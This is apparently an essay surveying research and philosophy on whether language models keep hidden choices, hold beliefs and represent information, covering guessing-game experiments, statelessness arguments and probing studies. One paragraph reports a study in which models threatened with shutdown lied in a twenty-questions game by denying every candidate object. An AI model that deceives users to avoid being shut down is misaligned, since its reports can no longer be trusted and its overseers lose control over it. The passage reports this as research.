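Luo and colleagues tried to train a Qwen model with 14 billion weights to keep a fixed choice, by penalising it whenever its probabilities for the ten items moved away from those at the first check. After this training, the reported number changed in 14 per cent of turns, down from 37 per cent, but the separate model that checked for contradictions still found them in every game. The training made the reported choice more stable without making the other answers agree with it.

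### Two hundred and fifty questions

Huang and colleagues' second game tests whether a model's answers could all describe one object. The model says it has thought of an object, and the user asks up to 250 questions comparing it with reference objects in volume, length, weight, density or hardness. The trial ends if the answers contradict each other, for example if the model says its object is heavier than an elephant and later says it is lighter than a cat. In 200 trials, GPT-4o contradicted itself after 74.55 questions on average and reached the end without a contradiction in 13.5 per cent. GPT-4o mini lasted 41.43 questions on average and never reached the end.

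Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions mainly to the lack of a stored object. A player with an object in mind only has to compare it with the reference object each time, whereas a player without one has to check every new answer against all the earlier ones. They also ran versions of the game in which GPT-4o received extra help:

| Help given to GPT-4o | Average questions before a contradiction | Trials without a contradiction |
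|---|---|---|
| None | 74.55 | 13.5% |
| Correct rankings of the reference objects | 55.34 | 3.0% |
| The chosen object, named at every step | 68.33 | 21.0% |
| Both | 87.81 | 27.5% |

These results undermine that explanation. When the prompt named the object at every step, the model had nothing to remember, but it still contradicted itself in 79 per cent of trials. Most of the contradictions in the original game could therefore have happened even if the model had held a stable hidden choice. Naming the object raised the pass rate by only 7.5 percentage points, and the first contradiction came slightly earlier on average.

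Small errors add up over such a long game. If each answer has a 0.6 per cent chance of causing a contradiction, only about 22 per cent of trials will get through 250 questions without one. Some of the errors were probably factual. When the object was named, the number of trials that failed on length fell from 57 to 21, but the number that failed on density rose from 27 to 55. Many everyday objects contain several materials, so it's often unclear whether they are denser than plastic, for example. Huang and colleagues rule out ignorance because the rankings made performance worse, but the rankings cover only the reference objects and don't show where the model's own object belongs.

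A pass wouldn't prove that the model had an object in mind either. Like the players in Wheeler's version, it could reread its earlier answers and avoid contradicting them.

### A number trick

The third test uses a magic trick with a guaranteed result. The user asks the model to think of four numbers, say 3, 8, 5 and 2, and then gives a series of instructions:

1. Repeat the four numbers, which gives 3, 8, 5, 2, 3, 8, 5, 2.
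2. Move some numbers from the front to the back. Moving one gives 8, 5, 2, 3, 8, 5, 2, 3.
3. Put the first three numbers somewhere in the middle. The sequence now begins and ends with 3.
4. Set the first number aside and remember it.
5. Rearrange and remove numbers according to a fixed pattern, which always leaves the number that was last, here the other 3.

The user then asks for the remaining number and the one set aside, which should always match. Without written reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B gave matching numbers in 39 of 150 trials, and no other model did so in more than 20. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek V3 went from 4 matching trials to 48. Among reasoning models, o3-mini gave matching numbers in 145 trials and DeepSeek-R1 in all 150.

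The failures without written reasoning have at least two possible causes. The model may never have picked four numbers, or it may have been unable to carry out so many dependent operations without writing any down. A reasoning model can succeed without an early choice by waiting for the final question, then picking four numbers in its reasoning, working through all the instructions and reporting the result. Huang and colleagues likewise regard written reasoning as a way around the problem. A model could also pass by naming the same number twice without doing any of the steps. About two thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini involved 7, a number that people also tend to pick when asked for one at random.

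As Huang and colleagues describe the games, the model's earlier replies are fixed text. If so, a reasoning model would have no reasoning of its own from the turn in which it supposedly made the choice, even if the provider normally keeps reasoning between turns. DeepSeek-R1's score of 0.64 in the number game is therefore weak evidence about whether it would remember a number it had picked in its hidden reasoning.

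### Hangman with private notes

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) compares models that kept their hidden reasoning with models that lost it. In hangman, one player picks a word and shows a blank for each letter, and the other guesses letters. When the researchers played against Gemini 3 in November 2025, its reasoning summary showed that it had picked "GALAXY". When they asked on the next turn whether the word contained an A, Gemini answered no, and its reasoning now referred to "JUNGLE". Both words have six letters, so the visible game showed no contradiction.

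In the main experiment, four open reasoning models each hosted 50 games. After four turns, the researchers made copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model for its secret word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret word was a particular word that fitted the game so far. To pass, the model had to confirm the word it had revealed, reject the alternatives, and not have given the word away earlier. The table shows the percentage of games passed.

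| What the model had from earlier turns | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Conversation plus Mem0, a memory system | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| All of its hidden reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| A short private note, rewritten each turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

Mem0 and three similar systems didn't help, because they stored details of the visible conversation, such as which letters the user had guessed. The private note worked because it put the secret word in the network's input text, hidden from the user. The note was usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning.

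The models succeeded less consistently in a second game, in which they played a patient with an undisclosed illness and a simulated medical student asked about symptoms. With only the visible conversation, they passed 2 to 26 per cent of games. The private note raised GPT-OSS 120B's pass rate from 26 to 96 per cent, but Qwen3 32B's only from 12 to 18 per cent. Qwen3 32B often revealed the illness, which counted as a failure.

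Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model restricted to the visible conversation can play such games properly, which requires both leaving the secret undetermined by the conversation and answering in line with one fixed secret. Suppose that "planet" and "magnet" both fit the game so far and the user guesses the letter P. The correct reply is yes if the secret is "planet" and no if it is "magnet". But the model has the same input in both cases, so it has the same probabilities for its reply and must be wrong in at least one of them.

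The argument assumes that either word could be the secret behind the same conversation. A model that always used "planet" would be a counterexample to the theorem as stated, because its replies would all be consistent with one word and the user would have other words to consider until the game was nearly over. The model could also use different words in games with different openings, as long as the text determined the word each time. The proof rules out only a choice that can vary while the visible text stays the same. Training is therefore the likelier explanation for the scores of 2 to 12 per cent, since the architecture would allow a model to settle on a word that depends on the text.

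In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) set up a twenty-questions game in which the choice was written down from the start. Each reply had to name the selected object in a field that stayed in the conversation. The researchers then copied the conversation and asked about a different object in each copy. Under neutral instructions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B never denied every candidate. When threatened with shutdown if they lost, Gemini denied every candidate in about 27 per cent of games, Qwen in 42 per cent and GPT-4o in none.

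Marioriyad and colleagues count such denials as deception. The written field makes this more plausible than in an ordinary guessing game, where a model that denies every candidate may not have chosen an object. But their measure would miss a model that said "yes" to two different objects, so the neutral result doesn't show that the choices were fully consistent.

### Looking for the choice inside the network

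Huang, Luo and Baldelli's teams inferred the choice from the models' answers and didn't search the internal vectors for it. Researchers have recovered secret words from the vectors of models that they had fine-tuned to give hints about one word. But the fine-tuning had put those words into the weights, so the models hadn't chosen them during a conversation.

A probe for a choice made during the game would need games with differently worded openings. If every game begins with the same text, the vectors at the model's acknowledgement, "Got it", are also the same, so no probe can use them to predict which of several numbers the sampler will draw later. With varied openings, a probe could test whether these vectors predict the number the model later gives. Even if they do, they might reflect only a general preference set up by the wording, and the model might still compute its answer afresh when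 asked.

A cache transplant could help test whether the model fixes its number at "Got it". Researchers could take the keys and values at "Got it" from a game in which the model later outputs 3 and put them into a game in which it outputs 7, leaving all the words unchanged. If the model had fixed its number at that point, it should output 3 in the second game, answer "yes" when asked if the number is 3, and answer "no" when asked if it is 7.

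## Whether belief requires a state that persists

In the guessing games, models usually had no fixed choice until one appeared in their input. A broader argument starts from statelessness and concludes that a language model has no beliefs at all, even about things it states openly:

1. A belief persists over time and guides what its holder says and does.
2. A language model retains nothing from one step to the next.
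3. Therefore, a language model has no beliefs.

The parts of the argument are easier to find than the whole. Perrier and Bennett defend a version of the premise about language models when they call agents built on them "ontologically stateless", even with external memory and tools, but they are writing about agency rather than belief. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) claims that "each turn begins from a blank slate" unless software adds a record of the model's state to the prompt.

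The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that the companion that chatbot users seem to talk to is an illusion, because "every step in your conversation is a separate processing event". Keeling and Street (2026) quote and criticise this argument in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They note that Birch allows for momentary mental states within a single forward pass, so he is arguing against a lasting believer, not against all belief.

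*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) comes closer to denying belief outright. In its example, someone asks a woman called Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to NYU, and she answers as she does because of her beliefs and her wish to be sincere. A language model produces a token, appends it to the input and repeats the process, which the paper takes as a sign that the model has no implicit beliefs about what words mean. But appending the token is also one way the model's earlier computation reaches its next step. The paper separately argues that because models are trained to predict tokens, any beliefs they have would be about correlations between tokens. That argument would apply equally to a model with a permanent memory.

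### What has to persist

Philosophers distinguish standing beliefs from occurrent ones. Someone who believes that Paris is in France still believes it while asleep or thinking about lunch, which makes it a standing belief. The belief becomes occurrent when it is active, for example when the person thinks about which country Paris is in.

Occurrent beliefs can be very brief. A driver who sees a red light, brakes and forgets the light a second later still believed, for that second, that the light was red. A belief that a language model held for only one forward pass would likewise be a belief, so the argument can at most show that models have no standing beliefs.

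Standing beliefs plausibly persist, but what persists can be an ability rather than a specific memory. Most people believe that 4,001 is larger than 17, although few have ever thought about that pair of numbers, so they probably have no memory of this fact. They can work it out whenever it matters, and they will still be able to tomorrow. A system that computes the answer afresh each time can also have this lasting ability to reach the answer and act on it.

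A language model has three places where something like a belief could lie:

| Place | How long it lasts | Can a conversation change it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | until the developer changes the model | no | Burundi is south of Rwanda |
| Text | as long as it stays in the input | yes | this user is a vegetarian |
| Cached states | as long as the software keeps or can rebuild them | yes | "France", computed at "Tower" |

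In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) assign standing representations to a model's weights and occurrent ones to its activations, the temporary results that a prompt produces. They draw this distinction in reply to the philosopher Grace Helton (2018), who argued that people have a belief only if they are obliged to revise it in response to strong counter-evidence, and that they are obliged to do so only if they can. A model's weights don't change in use, so a sceptic could conclude that they contain no beliefs.

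Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models learn from their prompts. A model given the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi may do better when asked for Marie Curie's, and in one experiment GPT-2 improved with each example much as an ideal statistical reasoner would. They suggest that, on Helton's view, a model could have occurrent beliefs that respond to evidence, while its weights contain fixed representations that guide its output but are not beliefs.

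Helton's requirement is a problem for the weights, which last but don't change, while the statelessness argument is a problem for the activations, which change but supposedly don't last. The text of the conversation both lasts and changes. Suppose a user mentions being a vegetarian and then discusses trains for twenty minutes. The fact is not in the weights, and it may not influence anything the model writes about trains. If the user then asks for a restaurant, a competent model will suggest one that serves vegetarian food, and if the user mentions having started to eat fish, the suggestions will change. Within the conversation, this looks like a standing belief that the model can revise. It depends on the weights and the text together, and the cache only saves computation.

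So the claim that a model retains nothing is false in the sense the argument needs. It is true only that, as long as the software keeps the whole text, the text and weights determine everything that passes between steps. This is also true of recurrent networks, which everyone agrees have state, so it does not rule out belief. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* itself mentions that chat services put the earlier conversation back into the input, and a model that receives the whole transcript does not start from a blank slate. The paper also cites evidence that models fail to hold choices they have not stated, but a belief that a model has already stated is in its text.

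### Three accounts of belief

Whether recomputing matters could still depend on what a belief is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's well-known dispositional account. On this account, people believe P if they are inclined to act in ways that would get them what they want if P and their other beliefs were true. For example, someone who wants to stay dry and believes it is raining will tend to take an umbrella.

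A dispositional definition of belief does not mention storage. Suppose engineers switch off the cache halfway through a reply. Apart from rounding, the probabilities of all possible continuations stay the same, so the model would respond to any question as before. Its dispositions are therefore the same, and on this definition, switching off the cache does not change whether it has beliefs.

*AI Wellbeing* calls this narrow dispositionalism. A wider version also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences, perhaps including feeling surprised to find the street dry. It is much harder to tell whether a language model could have those, and knowing whether its server uses a cache does not obviously help.

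Stalnaker's definition raises another difficulty because it pairs belief with desire, so a model with rich internal representations but no desires would have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein look for evidence of goals in Mei and colleagues' experiments with economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The older of two ChatGPT versions tended to offer more if it had already played the other role, while the newer version's offer stayed the same. The earlier round changed the older version's offer, presumably because that round was still in the text. However, a larger offer alone does not show what the model wanted, if it wanted anything.

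Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs if its behaviour is sufficiently complex and attributing beliefs and desires to it best explains that behaviour. Dennett compares mental states to patterns such as the glider in the Game of Life, a computer simulation in which fixed rules turn each cell of a grid on or off at every step, depending on its neighbours. A glider is a small group of cells that are on and that seems to travel diagonally across the grid. Dennett counts such a pattern as real because it allows a shorter description than a list of every cell.

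In the Game of Life, the program recomputes the whole grid at each tick, and after a few ticks a glider consists of different cells. The glider still persists in the sense that anyone who knows where it is now can predict where it will be later. An interpretationist can say the same of a belief that a network recomputes from the text at every step, provided that attributing the belief helps to predict what the model will write.

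Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, require an internal state that represents P and has the right effects on the rest of the system. The statelessness argument is strongest under this account, which concerns the system's internals as well as its behavior. But when the network recomputes a vector at an earlier position, it gets the same vector, and later positions draw on it through attention in the same way. If the cached vector qualified as an occurrent belief, the recomputed one should too. For standing beliefs, a representationalist may also require something that stays stored when not in use. The weights and the text are both stored. One can deny that either contains representations of the right kind, but that objection would apply equally to a machine that never recomputed anything.

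Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to settle the matter more easily than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect a model's internals completely. Some studies report that models distinguish internally between true and false statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann have argued that those studies are flawed. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose conditions that an internal representation would have to meet to count as a belief, and leave open whether any model meets them. They ask whether a model represents the truth and whether this representation helps guide its output. Researchers could investigate both questions with the cache on or off.

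*Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a different reason to think that no internal state of a language model is a belief. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas a state inside a language model is defective if it leads to wrong probabilities for the next token, whatever the facts are. If most of the training text repeats a myth, a state that helps the model repeat it isn't defective. In reply to a similar worry, Goldstein and Levinstein say that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text about it, such as a physics textbook. This doesn't quite answer the objection, since truth would then be useful to the model without being the standard that its states have to meet. A better reply may be that developers also train reasoning models on questions with checkable answers. This training penalizes states that lead to wrong answers, even if many people would have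 written the same answers.

### The bare model and the system around it

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that people who ask whether a language model believes something often confuse the "bare-bones" model with the chatbot built around it. The bare model is only a function that takes a text and returns probabilities, while the chatbot is a larger system that contains it. In Shanahan's example, Alice asks her friend Bob and a chatbot which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi, and in everyday speech we would say both knew it. But the bare model only produces likely continuations, and in Shanahan's view it no more believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda than an encyclopedia does. For the chatbot as a whole, the idea of belief at least makes sense. Shanahan still would not say that a simple question-answering system has beliefs, because it cannot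 check its words against the world or use "true" and "false" in all the ways people do.

Many readers took this as a claim that such systems are mere token predictors and can never have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects that reading. He asks when the word "belief" can appropriately be used without caveats. The word belongs in situations where someone goes to check whether a pot has water in it and reports back, which a chatbot that only exchanges text cannot do. Less caution is needed as a system gains image input, then the ability to fetch web pages or run code, and finally a robot body or one in a simulated world. Many commercial chatbots now have several of these abilities.

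None of Shanahan's reasons is about memory, but his distinction exposes another weakness in the statelessness argument. Only the bare function keeps nothing. The chatbot also includes the transcript, which grows with every token and every turn, so the chatbot's state changes at every step. Concluding that the chatbot is stateless because the function is stateless attributes a limitation of one part to the whole.

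### What the believer would be

If a chatbot has beliefs, it is not obvious what holds them. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists four candidates that David Chalmers considers: the model itself, the hardware running it, a virtual instance of the model spread over several machines, and a thread, which follows one conversation from machine to machine. In the abstract of a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers opts for entities tied to the memory of a conversation, which fits the thread. He credits them with "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether these are full beliefs. Congdon objects that philosophers will have to settle that question eventually.

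What persists depends on whether the believer is taken to be the weights, the conversation or the character. Suppose a user asks a model to play a medieval sailor who thinks the Earth is flat, then drops the game and asks for the Earth's circumference. The weights stay the same throughout, and thousands of other conversations also use them. The conversation continues after the role changes, and its transcript still records what the sailor said. The sailor character ends with the game. The sailor might believe that the Earth is flat, but it would be odd to attribute that belief to the weights, which also produce the correct circumference.

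Birch argues that only the written record lasts through a conversation. Successive turns might run in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas, and in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its sub-networks at a time, different turns may use different sub-networks. He compares this to a doctor who takes over a patient using a colleague's notes, which do not make the two doctors one person. Keeling and Street reply that two copies of the same model are unlike two ordinary doctors, and that if the second doctor had exactly the memories and dispositions of the first, it would be reasonable to see the second as a continuation of the first. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post, likewise points out that an online shopping cart is real and lasts, though no single machine has to hold it.

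The location of the servers should not matter much, because the same weights and text produce the same internal states in Virginia and Vancouver, apart from rounding. The choice of sub-networks should not matter much either. A mixture-of-experts model selects sub-networks anew for each token, even within a sentence, but it computes the selection from the text and its weights, so the selection is part of the one function that the model computes. Birch has a stronger case when a provider sends some turns to a larger or smaller model with different weights and perhaps different dispositions.

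The cache could matter on one view of persistence. Derek Parfit explained psychological continuity as overlapping chains of causal links between mental states, such as the link between an experience and a later memory of it. When the network uses a cache, a vector computed in one pass directly affects the next. Without a cache, the network recomputes the vector from the text, and the old vector has no influence except through the token it helped to choose. Someone who accepted only direct links between internal states would have to say that a believer's continuity can depend on a server setting that changes nothing in the conversation. If links through the chosen token also count, continuity does not depend on the cache.

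Keeling and Street avoid the issue by locating the mind outside the model. They argue that the believer is the character, which emerges between the user and one or more models and is recorded in the text. They mainly compare this to two people playing Dungeons and Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a bard. Attributing beliefs to the queen helps to predict the game, but Keeling and Street deny that she has a mind, because the two players' minds explain everything more simply. They argue that a chatbot's character has no such simpler explanation, so on an interpretationist view it plausibly has beliefs. They do not try to prove interpretationism.

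The weak point is the claim that there is no player behind the character. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's varied behaviour might come from one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. If that goal predicted the model's behaviour in every role, the model would be like a woman playing a queen, and the character's beliefs would be part of the performance.

### The transcript as a notebook

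In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and Chalmers defend the view that beliefs can exist outside the head. They describe Inga, who wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

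Clark and Chalmers don't count every written record as a belief. Otto's notebook entries count because he always has the notebook with him, can find things in it easily and trusts what it says without checking. Clark and Chalmers add, more tentatively, that he must have consciously accepted the information in the past.

A transcript meets the first two conditions well. It is part of the input at every step, and attention gives the network access to all of it, within the limits of the design. This access is more direct than Otto's access to his notebook, which he has to decide to open.

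The trust condition is more doubtful, since much of a transcript may consist of the user's statements, documents with mistakes or a character's lines. A sentence in the transcript becomes something like a belief only if the model relies on it when it answers, which researchers have to test case by case. Past acceptance is the hardest condition to meet, because the network has no record of whether a programmer wrote the model's side of the conversation.

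A more general reply is that a notebook supplements a mind that already has memory. Otto can read, knows what museums are, wants to see the exhibition and remembers that he has a notebook. Without all this, the address in it would be useless to him. According to this reply, a transcript has no such mind to supplement.

The reply is right that the text does nothing alone. But a language model's weights persist and make the text usable, because they store both the ability to process language and a great deal of general knowledge. The model lacks a separate memory of the conversation. A closer human case would be an Otto who kept his education but could form no new memories, like the person at the whiteboard in Levy and colleagues' comparison. He would depend entirely on written notes for anything recent, but would not need them to know what a museum is. If the reply is that only a creature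 with human-like memory can extend it with a notebook, a further argument is needed for why that kind of memory matters.

### Instability

The best remaining reason for doubt is that models may not behave consistently enough to have beliefs. Perrier and Bennett list sensitivity to wording as a problem separate from statelessness. Small changes to a prompt can lead to very different answers, and they point out that adding the conversation history doesn't fix this, because changes to the history can have the same effect. Goldstein and Levinstein, who are much more sympathetic to the idea that models have minds, call instability potentially the most serious threat to it. If a model gives contradictory answers when asked whether a bridge is safe and whether it is dangerous, attributing either belief to it doesn't help predict what it will do.

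This objection has force on all three accounts of belief. If it holds, the model has no steady disposition, the interpretationist has no useful pattern to work with, and the representationalist has reason to think that whatever is inside the model doesn't reliably guide its answers. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) takes no position on belief but explains what steadiness means here. Behaviour is robust if it would stay the same under minor changes in the surrounding conditions, including changes that never happen. Robust behaviour can still be unsuccessful, as when someone who always holds a map upside down consistently gets lost.

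One of Goldstein and Levinstein's two replies is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so a model that plays chess one day and writes poetry the next is no more inconsistent than two people with different interests. This accounts for differences between conversations, but not for different answers to two wordings of the same question at the same point in a conversation. If every rewording produced a new believer, one could attribute beliefs to a model after each answer but never use them to predict the next answer.

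The other reply is that the model's beliefs may be stable while its statements are not, because, like people, it sometimes tries to please the user by saying what it does not believe. This is possible, but inconsistent answers alone can't support it, since we would equally expect them from a model with no beliefs on the matter. Supporting it would take evidence from inside the model, or from tasks where the model has to act on the information instead of stating it.

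Requiring perfect consistency would also rule out beliefs that people hold. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) notes that many strict definitions of belief have this problem, and it adopts looser conditions, including sensitivity to new information and some logical consistency. People give different answers when a question is reworded, so the issue is how much a model's answers vary and on which subjects. A model that answers consistently about the capital of France but erratically about whether a bridge is safe might have a belief about the first and not the second.

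Better memory would not necessarily make a model more consistent. In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, researchers wrote the model's state into the prompt for use on later turns. Some models then scored close to zero on the paper's measure of inconsistent decisions, but others scored about 0.85, where higher scores mean less consistency. The inconsistent models also had the state in their prompts, so their inconsistency had some other cause. The cache would not make a difference either, because switching it off would leave a model's answers to every rewording of a question the same, apart from rounding.

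## What it takes for a cached or written state to represent something

Most trees in cool climates add one ring a year, so their rings carry information about their age. The rings don't represent the age to the tree, because nothing in the tree counts them. Similarly, a researcher may be able to read a number from a vector in a language model even if the model never uses that number.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains that, on Fred Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that P only if P is true. Representations can be false, so representing can't just be carrying information in this sense. In a looser, statistical sense, smoke carries information about fire if seeing smoke reduces uncertainty about whether there is a fire, even if theatres sometimes produce smoke without one. But this measure is symmetric, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about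 fire, and nobody would say that a fire represents its smoke.

### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria. She divides a network at some internal vector, so that one part computes the vector from the input and the other computes the output from the vector. The vectors that a network produces across the inputs of a task represent a property if:

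- **Information:** they carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses this information to do the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** a vector could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

In one of Harding's examples, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. For the researcher to be right, some vector must normally carry information about parts of speech, the rest of the network must rely on that vector, and in this case the vector must have had the value for a verb. On Harding's account, a representation is incorrect if it leads the rest of the network to treat the input as having a property it lacks. She offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

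Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available at the printer's. If its owner uses it to navigate, it represents the streets but not the ink, because nothing the owner does with the map concerns ink.

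Yetman leaves out misrepresentation, partly because inaccurate representations can still lead to success. A map that shows only the highways correctly is good enough for a driver who stays on them. But this example doesn't show that a state could represent something without being able to misrepresent it, since we can call the map inaccurate only because it represents the side streets too. Errors are also useful in experiments, because the kind of error a system makes is often the best evidence of what a state represents for that system.

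### The sceptic's case

The philosopher William Ramsey, whom Yetman quotes, complained in 2017 that researchers now call almost any state between a network's input and output a representation. He called the resulting theory of mind "utterly vacuous", because it amounts only to the claim that something inside the system affects what the system does. Harding and Yetman share this worry, so they set stricter criteria.

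A more thorough sceptic doubts that language models meet the stricter criteria. Yetman, who rejects this view, describes it as the claim that a model is a huge look-up table, which pairs each input with a stored output. A multiplication table up to 12 × 12 gives correct answers without calculating anything. A table could reproduce any finite function, so correct answers alone can't rule one out, and large networks can memorise a great deal. Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that language models work by "haphazardly stitching together" sequences from their training data. If a model only looked up stored outputs, a vector at a filler dot would just be a step towards finding an entry, and saying that it represents 77 would explain nothing.

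An ordinary table fails on inputs it doesn't contain, such as 13 × 12, but Yetman cites two experiments in which models did not fail on new inputs. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on records of Othello games with a quarter of the possible games missing, and it still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time on ordinary games. Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed a GPT model sixty colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34 per cent of the time. When the researchers rotated the colour space, so that familiar codes had unfamiliar names, the figure was 36 per cent. When they paired codes and names at random, it fell to 13 per cent.

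These results count against a table of exact matches, but a sceptic can propose a table of approximate matches instead. A translation program that groups words by the letter pairs they contain could translate "kitty" as *chaton*, the French for "kitten", without having seen "kitty" before, because "kitty" and "kitten" share "ki", "it" and "tt". Yetman replies that the program's categories are themselves representations of features of the input. The sceptic could accept that the program represents letter pairs and still deny that it represents cats. And if any useful way of grouping inputs counts as a representation, Ramsey's complaint would apply again.

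Harding also leaves room for an error theory, on which true explanations of a network describe either its overall behaviour or the movement of vectors inside it, and none refer to representations. The best reply is to show that describing a state by its content predicts the effects of changing it. Nanda and colleagues (2023), whose work Yetman describes, did this with the Othello network. They changed its internal vectors so that one square switched from "yours" to "mine", without changing the list of moves in the input. The network's predicted moves then fitted the altered board. This is strong evidence against the error theory for a small network trained on one game, but each claim about a large language model needs its own test.

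### Weights, text, vectors and cache

In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues against looking for a single kind of representation in a network. The weights, the text, the residual vectors and the cache can be tested separately.

| Candidate | What it can carry information about | How to test use | What an error would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | the training data and the world it describes | change the weights | a myth learned in training |
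| Text | the question and earlier steps | edit a word or number | a wrong carry in a multiplication |
| Residual vectors | the text so far and results computed from it | activation patching | "waltzes" treated as a verb |
| Cached keys and values | the same, plus any deleted text | cache transplant | a decision based on outdated facts |

The weights are the same for every input, so they carry no information about what a particular user has asked. They fall outside Harding's definition, which concerns vectors that vary with the input. But the weights do vary across possible training runs. For example, a model trained on books that place the Eiffel Tower in Rome would have different weights and would probably repeat the mistake.

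The best evidence that written text can represent something comes from an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues altered the carries in a model's written multiplications. When the model used an altered carry in later steps, it relied on a wrong number as if it were correct, so the written carry meets all three of Harding's criteria. The irrelevant search records in the maze experiments fail the first criterion because they contained no information about the maze the model was solving.

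Harding's candidate for a representation in a transformer is the residual vector at a given layer and position, which the layers below compute and the layers above use. In a row of dots, the layers above the vector help predict the next dot, but the use that matters happens several positions later, where the model computes the answer from keys and values that attention retrieves.

Keys and values are computed from the residual vector by fixed operations, so they can't contain information that the vector lacks, but they can contain less. Gemma's residual vector has 2,560 numbers, while one layer's keys and values have 2,048 in total. If a layer's keys and values omit some information, later positions can't get it through that layer, even if a probe can recover it from the residual vector. A key only affects how much attention a position receives, so it may help later positions locate information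 rather than supply it.

Li's experiment with order cancellations is a good example of an error in the cache. After he changed the order's status in the text, the old cache entries still affected the decision, even though they were now wrong about the order. The passcode in the MEMENTO experiment is more like the tree rings, because a probe could read many of its digits from the cache, but nobody tested whether the model used them.

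### The numbers at the dots

The atomic numbers and other values that the logit lens decodes at filler dots are a good test of the criteria, because the dots themselves contain no information about the question.

The evidence that the vectors carry information is strong. *Reading Between the Dots* gave DeepSeek V3 equation problems, including one where the model has to double 50 and subtract 21 to get a middle value, 79, which it then uses to compute the answer. Across all correctly answered problems, the middle value was among the lens's top five numbers 95 per cent of the time, while the starting value was among them only 22 per cent of the time. The vectors therefore don't just copy numbers from the question. Each problem's middle value appeared in the list from another problem only about 1 per cent of the time.

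*Probing Classifiers* (2021) warns that a successful readout can be hard to interpret. A powerful probe may extract information that the network couldn't use, though this is less of a worry with the logit lens, which needs no training. A readout can also pick up something that merely correlates with the feature of interest. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal vectors. The probes worked well until the researchers tested them on negated statements, where some did worse than chance, evidently because they had learned to detect something other than truth.

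The transplants provide evidence that the model uses the cached information. On questions about the sum of two atomic numbers, the second number was readable with the lens at 16 of the 53 filler positions. Transplanting the cache entries at those 16 positions moved the donor's answer up 49 places, compared with 58 for all 53 and 12 for the other 37. The model therefore relies mostly on the positions where the number is readable.

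It is less certain what exactly the model uses. The entries that carry information about the number 5 may also carry the name "boron", and a transplant moves both. In the one-fact questions, both questions in each pair added the same number, so the transplant couldn't show whether the dots supplied the fact or the finished sum. Pairs with different numbers could separate these possibilities. Suppose the donor question is Mozart's age at death plus 93, and the target is the atomic number of silicon plus 62:

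- If the dots supply Mozart's age and the model adds 62 later, the transplant should favour 35 + 62 = 97.
- If they supply the finished sum, it should favour 35 + 93 = 128.
- If they make no difference, the model should still favour 14 + 62 = 76.

Misrepresentation is the criterion with the least evidence. An example would be a model that computes tungsten's atomic number as 75 instead of 74 at the dots, and then answers 81 when asked to add carbon's 6. The one-fact experiment was unlikely to find such cases because the researchers had removed facts that the model didn't reliably know. When the model answered two-fact questions incorrectly, the sum was usually missing rather than misrepresented.

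The transplants create errors. When Mozart's age was transplanted into a question about silicon, where it is the wrong number, the model sometimes gave the donor's answer. This probably satisfies Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible in principle. To find errors that occur without a transplant, researchers could look for wrong answers that a wrong number at the dots would explain, then substitute the right number and check whether the answer becomes correct.

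Yetman's requirement of robust behaviour is also hard to meet on the two-fact questions, where filler barely raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy. The equation problems are a better case, because filler nearly doubled accuracy on them.

### The same words for a reader and for the model

The same symbols can be both language and computational state without having two meanings. A shopkeeper's running total is state, because the next total depends on it, and an auditor who reads it later takes it to mean the same amount of money. Levy and colleagues, by contrast, argue that reasoning tokens are language to a reader and computational state to the model, and that these are two completely different kinds of thing rather than two perspectives on the same content.

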